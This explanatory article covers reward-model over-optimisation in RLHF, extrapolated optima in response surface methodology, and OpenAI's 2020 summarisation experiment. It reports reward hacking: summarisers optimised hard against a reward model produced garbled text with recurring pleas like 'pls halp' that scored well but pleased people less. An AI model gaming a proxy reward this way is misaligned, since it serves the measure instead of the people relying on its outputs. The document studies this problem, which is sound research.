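# Over-optimisation of proxy reward models and the unreliability of optima found by extrapolation

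## Optimising a learned score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number for how good the answer is. Developers build one when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a chatbot's helpfulness. They train the reward model on human judgements, then adjust a language model until its answers score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

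The learned score is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality people actually want. Optimising a system for the proxy reward usually improves the true reward at first. If developers keep optimising, the true reward may peak and then fall while the proxy reward continues to rise. Researchers call this range over-optimisation. Some researchers have measured where the peak lies. Others have estimated it from an equation fitted to a few measurements, sometimes placing it well outside the range they had tested.

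### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a pile of comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. To get from these marks to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as the standard recipe. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

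$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its weights to minimise the average negative logarithm of the probability above over all comparisons, where A is the answer people chose.

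Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 1.4 means little until someone fixes the zero point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets the average score of the starting model's answers to zero, and the curves discussed below use the same convention. Training constrains the scores only through the answers that people compared. The network also scores answers unlike any of those, but no human judgement supports these scores.

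### Two ways of optimising against it

In the simpler method, best-of-n, the developer draws n answers from the language model, scores them with the proxy reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model's weights don't change. A larger n means more optimisation pressure.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model, and maximise

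$$\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy reward}] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\text{optimised model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P(x) is the optimised model's probability of giving answer x, and Q(x) is the starting model's. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a model gave two answers equally often before training and always gives the first one afterwards, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that the penalty is meant to keep the model near the outputs on which the reward model is still accurate.

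*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) states the exact solution to the penalised problem, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one answer's proxy reward is two points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.5.

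KL divergence also serves as a scale for optimisation pressure, and many over-optimisation curves have its square root, d, on the horizontal axis. For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement at all:

$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by ranking every answer the starting model might give by its proxy reward. An answer's position in the ranking, u, runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. Substituting the two densities into the definition of KL divergence and integrating gives log n − (n − 1)/n, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) sets out. For n = 16, log 16 is 2.77 and 15/16 is 0.94, so the divergence is about 1.8 nats and its square root, d,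 is about 1.35.

The formula includes neither the reward model nor the language model, so plotting best-of-n results against d only relabels the number of samples on a heavily compressed scale. d is about 2.4 at n = 1,000 and only about 3.2 at n = 60,000, so a small step to the right on such a chart can require tens of thousands of extra samples.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Selection can at best return the good answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer draws. The formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases. It overstates the divergence when the same answer appears repeatedly among the n draws. They also show that if no single answer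 has a probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 16 and answers no likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long free-form answers at moderate n, but not for yes-or-no questions.

### The two curves

Measuring the true reward directly is expensive because it means asking people. Gao and colleagues instead used one large reward model, which they called the gold reward model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised against those proxies, and plotted both rewards against d. The proxy reward rises almost linearly. The gold reward also rises at first, though less steeply, then flattens and falls. The two curves separate well before the gold reward peaks, so a gap between them does not by itself mean that the system has passed the peak.

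The smooth rise and fall in gold reward appears only in the average over many prompts. One of the prompts Gao and colleagues used was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When they drew 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 draws, the highest-scoring answer was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was about a pothole, and the gold reward was back up at 0.55.

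A held-out reward model can also serve as the gold reward model. Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization*, in the same book, reproduces a result by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against the first reward model. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the model does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but that reward does not quite match the intended goal.

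This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with the later, more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The adage is too vague to predict a curve from, because a measure can stop being good in several ways and only some produce a peak.

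### Why selection disappoints

The mildest form of over-optimisation needs only random error. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options, with errors that average out to zero, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That option is probably good, but its estimate is probably too high, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the *optimizer's curse* and proved that the chosen option turns out worse on average than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. Auction theorists and statisticians know it as the winner's curse. If the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the error for the best of three and about two for the best of 30, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

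For a reward model the simplest version is

proxy reward = true reward + noise

where both terms follow normal (Gaussian) distributions and the noise is independent of the true reward. Gao and colleagues prove that an answer whose proxy reward lies a given distance above average then has an expected true reward above average by that distance multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

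When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. The covariance of the proxy reward with the true reward is Var(true), because the noise is uncorrelated with the true reward.

Take a true reward with standard deviation 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.75. The variances are 1 and 0.5625, the proxy reward has standard deviation 1.25, and the multiplier is 1/1.5625 = 0.64. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 1.77 × 1.25 ≈ 2.21. The true reward rises by 0.64 × 2.21 ≈ 1.41. Over a third of the apparent gain was luck. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

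| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Expected gain in proxy reward | Expected gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.21 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.05 | 2.59 |

Losses of this kind can be large in practice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

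### Noise alone gives no peak

The values in the last column of the table never fall, whatever variances are chosen, because the multiplier is always between zero and one. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the true reward, the multiplier drops to 0.1, but the true reward still rises slowly for as long as the proxy reward does. Gao and colleagues' gold reward did fall, so they conclude that something other than independent Gaussian noise caused the fall.

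Letting the error correlate with the true reward is not enough to produce a peak in the true reward either. Majka and El-Mhamdi allowed this correlation, kept both variables Gaussian, and found that the true reward still grows without limit as the proxy reward does, provided the true reward varies more than the error. If it varies less, a strong negative correlation can make the true reward fall as the proxy reward rises. But the relationship is still linear, so the true reward would fall from the start, without peaking first.

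The shape of the noise matters more. If errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous values are rare but not vanishingly so, the highest proxy rewards eventually go to answers of unremarkable quality with extremely large errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward can then fall back to the starting model's level as the required proxy reward increases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds a strong effect when the tails are thick enough and only a very weak one when errors are normal. Heavy-tailed noise can therefore produce a peak in true reward, but if the noise is independent of quality, it cannot take the average true reward below where it started, because selecting on the proxy reward still favours better answers, if only slightly. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also showed little sign of heavy tails. For example,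 the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model looked roughly normal.

The remaining errors depend on the answer, and some grow as answers become less familiar. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer was always better. The model may score length itself, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any the judges saw, past the point where more text helps. Gao and colleagues expect errors on unfamiliar answers to be the main cause of the decline they measured, though their experiment did not isolate them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also describes optimisation moving into regions where the reward model had little training data. Errors can also differ between good and bad answers without any move towards unfamiliar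 ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have a wider spread of scores.

The cause matters for predicting the peak. *Embedded Agency* (2019), using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, distinguishes regressional Goodhart, the loss from noise, from extremal Goodhart, the breakdown under strong optimisation. It likens the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that the breakdown may not be observable at all under weak optimisation. Measurements from the early part of a curve may therefore contain almost no information about where it turns.

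### Three ways of finding a peak

A peak is measured when someone has recorded the true or gold reward on both sides of it and found it lower there by more than the measurement error. The peak's position is still uncertain by about the spacing of the measurements. Its height is probably a little overstated, because picking the highest of several noisy readings favours those with upward errors, which is the winner's curse again.

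The researcher can refine the estimate of the best setting by interpolation, which means fitting a curve through the measurements and taking its maximum. This maximum may lie at an untested setting between two tested ones. The choice of functional form affects the result somewhat, but the measurements on either side limit the error from a bad choice.

An extrapolated peak lies beyond the last measurement. The measured reward may still be rising at that point, in which case the predicted decline comes entirely from the fitted equation. Suppose the gold reward is 0 at d = 0, 0.9 at d = 1 and 1.6 at d = 2. A parabola through these points peaks at d = 5. If the last reading had been 1.5, the peak would be at 3.5, and if it had been 1.7, at 9.5. If the readings had instead come from d = 0, 4 and 8 on the original parabola, where the values are 0, 2.4 and 1.6, the same error of 0.1 in the last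 reading would move the peak only to about 4.9 or 5.1.

Better measurements would remove that sensitivity, but they would not determine which equation to use. The curve 4.05 × (1 − 0.778ᵈ) passes through the same three early points, to within rounding, but levels off at 4.05 instead of peaking. Distinguishing the two curves requires a confirmation run, meaning a new measurement at the predicted peak. A second measurement some way past the peak is preferable too, because matching the predicted height does not show that the curve starts to fall there.

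## Fitting a quadratic surface to an experiment and finding its maximum

The practice of fitting a quadratic equation to a few measurements and reading off its maximum comes from the chemical industry. The statistician George Box joined the British chemical company ICI in 1948 and suggested that designed experiments might improve its processes. Box (1999) recalled in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II* that the chemists derided the idea. They had already tried large experiments planned entirely in advance, and had abandoned them after a few runs, when the early results showed that they were varying the wrong things. Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson developed an alternative in which the results of each small experiment determine where to run the next. They published the method, which statisticians now call response surface methodology, in *On the Experimental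 Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (Box and Wilson, 1951, reprinted 1992).

The response is whatever the experimenter wants to improve, and the response surface is an equation relating it to the experiment's settings. Box and Wilson treated the quadratic as a local approximation, useful near the measurements it was fitted to. They recommended extra runs to check whether interesting features of the fitted surface were real.

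### A chemical process with two settings

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) teaches the method with a worked example in its engineering handbook. In the *Single response* pages, an engineer wants to raise the yield of a process by changing its temperature and reaction time. For safety, the temperature must stay between 50 and 250°C and the time between 150 and 500 minutes. The process currently runs at 200°C for 200 minutes. Five runs at those settings gave yields that ranged from 29.7% to 48.3% and averaged 41.5%.

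The engineer also tries the four combinations of 170 or 230°C with 150 or 250 minutes, and fits a plane to all nine results. Coded units put the two settings on a common scale: zero is the centre of the experiment, and one unit is 30°C or 50 minutes. With x₁ for temperature and x₂ for time, the fitted plane is

$$\hat y = 40.6 - 1.29x_1 + 11.14x_2$$

The plane rises fastest in the direction given by its two slopes, which here means lowering the temperature by about 3.5°C for every 50 minutes added. The method of steepest ascent consists of moving in that direction and measuring the yield along the way. A plane has no maximum, so the equation doesn't show where to stop. The engineer continues until the measured yield stops improving, then runs a new experiment there.

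Three such steps lead to roughly 190°C and 350 minutes, where NIST found significant curvature. A plane no longer fits, and a quadratic needs at least three levels of each setting. The engineer therefore uses a central composite design, which here has 13 runs:

- four corner runs, combining 159.5 or 219.5°C with 300 or 400 minutes
- five runs at the centre, 189.5°C and 350 minutes
- four axial runs, which change only one setting at a time, to 147 or 232°C or to 279 or 421 minutes

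The axial runs are 1.414 coded units from the centre. This distance is the fourth root of the number of corner runs, a rule given in the course notes *Response Surfaces*. This choice makes the precision of a prediction depend only on its distance from the centre. The repeated centre runs show how much the yield varies when the settings stay the same.

### The fitted maximum

The quadratic that NIST fitted to the 13 yields is

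$$\hat y = 72.0 - 11.78x_1 - 7.25x_1^2 + 0.74x_2 - 7.55x_2^2 - 4.85x_1x_2$$

For any number of settings, the same kind of equation has the compact form

$$\hat y = b_0 + x'b + x'Bx$$

Here x is the list of settings, b holds the linear coefficients, and B is a symmetric matrix of the quadratic ones. The coefficients of the squares go on the diagonal of B, and half of each interaction coefficient goes on either side of it:

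$$b = \begin{pmatrix} -11.78 \\ 0.74 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} -7.25 & -2.425 \\ -2.425 & -7.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

The slope of the surface at x is b + 2Bx. Setting it to zero gives the stationary point, where the surface is level:

$$x^* = -\tfrac{1}{2}B^{-1}b$$

For the chemical process, x* is (−0.93, 0.35) in coded units, or 161.64°C and about 367 minutes. The predicted yield there is 77.59%.

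A stationary point can also be a minimum or a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. The eigenvalues of B, which are the curvatures of the surface along its principal axes, determine which type it is. Moving a distance w from the stationary point along an axis with eigenvalue λ changes the response by λw², so the point is a maximum if every eigenvalue is negative, a minimum if every one is positive, and a saddle if the signs are mixed. The signs on the diagonal of B are not enough to identify a maximum. Both diagonal entries are negative for the surface −x₁² − x₂² + 4x₁x₂, but its stationary point is a saddle, because the response falls when either setting changes alone and rises when both increase together. The chemical process has eigenvalues of −4.97 and −9.83, so its stationary point is a maximum.

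Saddles occur in practice. *Response-Surface Methods in R, Using rsm*, adapted from a 2009 article by Lenth, analyses an experiment in which Box and colleagues varied four dimensions of paper helicopters to make them fly longer. The stationary point was close to the tested designs and had a predicted flight of about 3.7 seconds, but one eigenvalue was positive, so flights were predicted to get longer in both directions along the corresponding axis. Box and colleagues made more helicopters along this axis and found the most promising place for the next experiment about 3.5 coded units away.

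The predicted maximum of the chemical process is about one coded unit from the centre and inside the square formed by the corner runs, so it is an interpolated optimum. The engineer made a confirmation run at those settings and obtained 76.5%, which NIST considers satisfactorily close to the predicted 77.59%.

That run is good evidence that the process has improved greatly on its original 41.5%, but weak evidence about smaller differences. Single runs scatter around the fitted surface with a standard deviation of about 5.8 percentage points, so a difference of 1.1 points could easily be luck. One run also cannot establish the predicted gain of 5.6 points over the fitted yield at the centre of the second experiment. Averaging eight runs at the predicted settings would reduce the standard error to about two points.

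### Uncertainty about the location

If the engineer repeated the whole experiment, the yields would differ slightly and the fitted surface would have its maximum somewhere else, as NIST points out. The size of this uncertainty is easiest to see with one setting. The curve b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² has its peak at

$$x^* = -\frac{b_1}{2b_2}$$

The curvature b₂ is in the denominator, so an error in b₂ matters most when b₂ is close to zero. Suppose b₁ is exactly 1 and the estimate of b₂ is −0.1, which puts the peak at 5. If b₂ has a standard error of 0.03, values within two standard errors run from −0.16 to −0.04 and put the peak anywhere from 3.1 to 12.5. If the standard error is 0.06, the range runs from −0.22 to +0.02, which includes zero, where the curve is a straight line with no peak. The interval for the peak then starts at about 2.3 and has no upper limit.

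Box and J. S. Hunter published a version for several settings in 1954. At the true stationary point the true slope is zero. Their confidence region therefore contains every point t at which the estimated slope, d(t) = b + 2Bt, is close enough to zero to be explained by noise:

$$d(t)'\,[\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\,d(t)]^{-1}\,d(t) \le k\,F_{k,\,n-p}$$

Here k is the number of settings, n the number of runs and p the number of fitted coefficients. F is the cut-off from the F distribution for the desired confidence level.

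A good fit does not guarantee a small confidence region for the maximum. The textbook chapter *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* describes an experiment where the quadratic explains 84% of the variation and the fitted maximum is near the centre. The 90% region is closed, but the 95% region is not, and it covers much of the area around the design. The chapter adds that a large region can be good news, because it may mean the surface is nearly flat and the experimenter can choose the cheapest settings.

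The formula gives a similar result for NIST's chemical process. The 95% region excludes the centre of the experiment, so the optimum is probably not there. But the region extends without limit towards lower temperatures and longer times, because the eigenvalue of −4.97 has a standard error of about 2. NIST describes both eigenvalues as quite far from zero, which is true of their size but less true relative to the noise. The data support running the process cooler than 189.5°C but don't determine how much cooler.

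The Box-Hunter region is also hard to interpret because it locates a stationary point, and whether that point is a maximum depends on the true eigenvalues, which are unknown. Gibb, Lu and Carter (2007), in *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Optimal Operating Conditions in Response Surface Methodology*, proposed instead finding the best point within the experimental region, a point that exists whatever the surface's shape. Their method generates thousands of artificial data sets by reshuffling the errors of the original fit. It then refits the quadratic to each data set, records the best point, and draws a boundary around most of those points.

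The resulting region cannot extend past the tested settings, but with few runs it is too small. Gibb and colleagues simulated experiments of 13 runs, as in NIST's example, on a surface with a true maximum inside the tested range. The region needed a nominal confidence level of about 99.5% to contain the true optimum 90% of the time. Coverage approached the nominal level only as they added runs.

### Maxima far from the data

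When an eigenvalue is close to zero, the fitted stationary point can lie far outside the tested region. *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* gives an example with two settings, each tested between −1 and 1. Every coefficient is highly significant, and both eigenvalues are negative (−12.7 and −0.51), so the stationary point is a maximum. It lies at (−5.2, −2.7), where the predicted response is 71.2, compared with 50.3 at the centre.

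The surface is a long, gently rising ridge, and the position of its summit depends on the slight curvature along it. The interaction coefficient is 11.1, with a standard error of 0.38. With the other coefficients fixed, raising it by one standard error moves the maximum to (−7.6, −4.3), and lowering it by one moves the maximum to (−4.0, −1.9). The chapter advises moving the next experiment only part of the way to the predicted maximum.

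*Response-Surface Methods in R, Using rsm* contains a more extreme case, from an experiment on carbon monoxide. The experimenters varied the ethanol setting from 0.1 to 0.3 and the air-fuel ratio from 14 to 16. The fitted surface has eigenvalues of 0.19 and −8.89, and its stationary point is near (−15, 15) in coded units. In the original units, this is an ethanol setting of about −1.3, which is impossible, and an air-fuel ratio of about 30.

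The article explains the instability by writing the inverse of B in terms of its eigenvalues λⱼ and the directions uⱼ of the principal axes:

$$B^{-1} = \sum_j \frac{1}{\lambda_j}\,u_j u_j'$$

A tiny eigenvalue contributes almost nothing to B, so it barely affects the fit. But its reciprocal can dominate B⁻¹, which determines the stationary point. The rsm software therefore treats eigenvalues near zero as zero and returns the nearest point on the ridge. In the carbon monoxide experiment, this moves the reported point to (−0.06, −0.06), almost at the centre.

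The predicted height of a distant maximum is unreliable too. The variance of a prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) = \sigma^2\, z'(X'X)^{-1}z$$

where σ² is the variance of a single measurement and X records the settings of all the runs. The vector z contains a 1, the settings at which the experimenter wants a prediction, their squares and their products. At a distance r from the centre, the squares and products grow like r². The variance multiplies z by itself, so it eventually grows like r⁴. For NIST's 13-run design, the formula becomes

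$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) \approx \sigma^2\,(0.2 - 0.075r^2 + 0.144r^4)$$

With σ estimated at 5.77 points, the standard error of the predicted yield is as follows.

| Distance from centre (coded units) | Standard error of predicted yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 |
| 1 (near the predicted maximum) | 3.0 |
| 1.41 (edge of the design) | 4.6 |
| 2 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 35 |
| 8 | 140 |

The standard error quadruples as the distance from the centre doubles from four units to eight. Even at four units it is so large that the prediction is almost useless, since a yield must lie between 0% and 100%.

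Ridge analysis is the standard way to use a fitted quadratic without jumping to a remote maximum. Instead of asking for the highest point anywhere, the experimenter asks for the highest point at a chosen distance R from the centre. The solution is

$$x = -\tfrac{1}{2}(B - \mu I)^{-1}b$$

where I is the identity matrix and μ is a number larger than the largest eigenvalue of B. Each value of μ corresponds to one distance, and larger values give points closer to the centre. Increasing R step by step traces a curved path of steepest ascent over the quadratic surface.

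For the rising ridge with its maximum at (−5.2, −2.7), the best point at a distance of 1 is about (−0.99, −0.12), where the predicted response is 58.7. The experimenter can therefore get about 40% of the predicted gain without leaving the tested square, and then measure again.

Standard errors along the path show when to stop. *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* applies the method to a chemical conversion experiment with four settings, where the fitted surface is a saddle. The predicted response rises from 40.2 at the centre to 55.6 at the edge of the design, 1.4 units away, and to 64.6 at two units. Between the edge and two units, the standard error of the prediction rises from 9.6 to 16.5. The chapter suggests collecting more data near the edge before going further.

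### A peak on a curve that never turns

All these standard errors and confidence regions assume that the true surface is quadratic. They do not include the error from fitting the wrong functional form, which can produce a false peak even when the data contain no noise.

Take the curve y = 1 − e^(−x), which rises steadily towards 1 and never falls. Suppose someone measures it without any noise at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, and gets 0, 0.393 and 0.632. Exactly one parabola passes through these points:

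$$\hat y = 0.942x - 0.310x^2$$

The parabola stays within about 0.005 of the true curve between x = 0 and x = 1. It peaks at x = 0.942/(2 × 0.310) ≈ 1.52, with a height of 0.72, then falls to about 0.04 at x = 3, where the true value is 0.95.

The true value at x = 1.52 is 0.78, slightly better than predicted, so a confirmation run there could seem successful. A second run past the peak, for example at x = 3, would reveal the mistake.

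Refitting with a different range of measurements is another check. The table shows the results when the three equally spaced measurements extend further along the same curve.

| Measurements at x = | Fitted peak | Fitted height | True value at the fitted peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.52 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.08 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 3.31 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

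The fitted peak moves outwards as the range widens, so it probably comes from the parabola rather than the process. In the last row, the peak is inside the measured range, although the reading at x = 4 is the highest of the three. An optimum between two tested settings therefore may not have been measured.

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, distinguished "variance error", which is caused by noise, from "bias error", which is caused by fitting an equation that cannot match the true surface. If only noise mattered, experimenters should spread their measurements as widely as possible, because a wider spread determines the coefficients more precisely. But a simple equation approximates the true surface less well over a wider range.

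Box and Draper calculated how widely to spread the measurements when fitting a straight line between −1 and 1 if the true curve is a parabola. They measured spread as the root mean square distance of the measurements from the centre. The best spread is 0.58 if bias is the only source of error, 0.62 if bias and noise contribute equally, and still only 0.72 if noise contributes four times as much as bias. They suggested that, if a designer had to ignore one kind of error, it might be better to ignore the noise. Their calculation concerns the average error over a region, not the position of a maximum, but it shows how misleading it can be to plan an experiment around noise alone.

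A parabola can also misplace a real peak if the true curve is steeper on one side than the other. This matters when researchers use parabolas to decide how to divide training compute.

### Keeping the search near the data

An experimenter varying two settings can see on a chart whether a predicted optimum is close to the measurements. This is harder with ten settings, because each may be within its tested range while the combination is unlike anything in the data. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt built a safeguard against this into JMP, a statistics program made by their employer, SAS, and described it in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (2022).

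For linear regression, including quadratic surfaces, their safeguard uses leverage:

$$h = z'(X'X)^{-1}z$$

This is the variance of a prediction divided by σ², which, as described above, grew with the fourth power of distance. Under a common rule, which the program can apply, a point counts as extrapolated if its leverage exceeds the highest leverage in the original data. NIST's predicted maximum is well below that limit, with a leverage of about 0.27 compared with 0.63 for the corner and axial runs.

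Ash and colleagues fitted a linear model of disease progression to ten variables from more than 400 people with diabetes, then used a program to find the values that maximised the prediction. The solution had a leverage of 8.62, whereas no patient in the training data exceeded 0.18. The standard error of the prediction was therefore about seven times as large as for the patient with the highest leverage. The solution also combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is physically impossible because LDL is part of the total.

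To avoid this, they search only among points below the leverage limit. For other models, such as neural networks, they replace leverage with a regularised version of Hotelling's T², which measures how far a point is from the average of the data, allowing for correlations between the variables. The limit is the average T² in the training data plus three standard deviations. Because this boundary is curved, the program searches within it using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines its best candidates.

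The restriction may barely lower the predicted quality of the optimum. In a second example, Ash and colleagues trained a neural network on 6,253 production runs from a maker of steel drive shafts and searched for settings that would reduce surface defects. The restricted optimum had practically the same predicted quality as the unrestricted one, and its settings were much more plausible. Ash and colleagues did not report a confirmation run at either optimum.

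Ash and colleagues say unrestricted optima are often extrapolated, but they support this with the two examples and give no rate. Their simulations tested how well the T² limit detects extrapolated points. In the main simulations, it wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of acceptable points. It often missed mild extrapolation and performed poorly when there were many more variables than observations. A leverage or T² limit cannot detect a wrong functional form within the range of the data, such as the parabola fitted to measurements at 0, 2 and 4.

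Extrapolating a short distance can still work well, especially with measurements at each step. *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* describes an experiment on plasma etching, a step in making computer chips, whose goal was an etch rate of about 1,000 ångströms per minute. The best of the original runs reached 890. A plane fitted to those runs predicted rates of 854, 949 and 1,044 at three points along the path of steepest ascent, the last well outside the square of tested settings. The measured rates were 845, 950 and 1,040. The chapter still recommends a new experiment around the best point before going further, because the direction of improvement may have changed.

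Researchers have also used these designs in machine learning. *Optimization of Actuarial Neural Networks with Response Surface Methodology* (2024) used a central composite design to tune the training settings of a neural network for insurance. This design avoids testing every combination of three or more levels per setting, a number that grows exponentially with the number of settings. In RLHF, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) studied changes to the reward model with a factorial design, the kind that supplies the corner runs in NIST's example. Those runs took about 770 GPU-hours. When runs need this much compute, fitting a quadratic to a few of them is an attractive substitute for a wider search. One group has fitted such a surface to the two rewards of a dialogue model.

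## Summaries judged by people and mathematics answers checked for correctness

In two experiments published in 2020 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI optimised language models past the point where more optimisation helped. People judged the outputs of the first experiment, and the researchers checked those of the second against known answers, so neither evaluation relied on another reward model.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

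Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They trained a reward model on paid labellers' comparisons of summaries, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to raise the language models' scores.

To test how far they could optimise summarisers against a reward model, the researchers trained several against one with 1.3 billion parameters, using different values of β, the strength of the penalty. Labellers compared each summariser's output with the summary written by the post's author. The actual preference rate is the share of these comparisons that the summariser won, and the reward model's scores give a predicted rate.

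Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences. The tests went up to a KL divergence of 250 nats, or d ≈ 15.8. Best-of-n could never reach that divergence, since by the usual formula it would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples.

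The summaries at 250 nats were long and strange, but still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. The summary of a man's post asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The summary of a tenant's post about a broken fridge included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer". The same misspellings and phrases recur across the summaries, and most of the published examples end with a plea such as "pls halp".

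Tests of the project's later reward models suggest where such habits came from. The researchers added "What should I do?" to posters' own summaries on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered version about two times in three, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about one time in four. The larger model also favoured longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version about 65% of the time, while people preferred it about 76% of the time.

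### Locating the peak in human preference

Stiennon and colleagues measured the decline, so the evidence for a peak does not depend on an extrapolated equation. The peak's position is much less certain, because they plotted the predicted and actual rates without tabulating them and did not list the values of β or give a number for the peak.

Their appendix does show how coarse a control β is. It lists three summarisers trained against the same reward model:

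| β | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 4.4 |

Halving β multiplied the KL divergence by five. If the middle one of these three summarisers were the best, the peak could lie anywhere from 3.8 to 19 nats.

Human judgements are noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of test comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. Even ignoring differences between labellers, it takes about 780 comparisons per summariser to separate true preference rates of 60% and 55% by two standard errors. Differences near a flat peak are smaller, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

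OpenAI's web page on the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the authors' summaries. Quality therefore seems to have peaked roughly where predicted reward reached the top of the range for ordinary human summaries.

The reward model's training data also consisted of summaries far below 250 nats. Stiennon and colleagues report in their appendix that it learned from about 47,000 comparisons, of which only about 1,300 included the most heavily optimised summaries, which came from best-of-63 at 3.2 nats. For the next reward model, the researchers added more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from the summarisers at 9.4 and 19 nats. They then trained their final summarisers against the new reward models, stopping at 18 nats for the smaller summariser and 14 for the larger. Labellers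 preferred the smaller summariser's output to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time, and the larger one's about 70% of the time.

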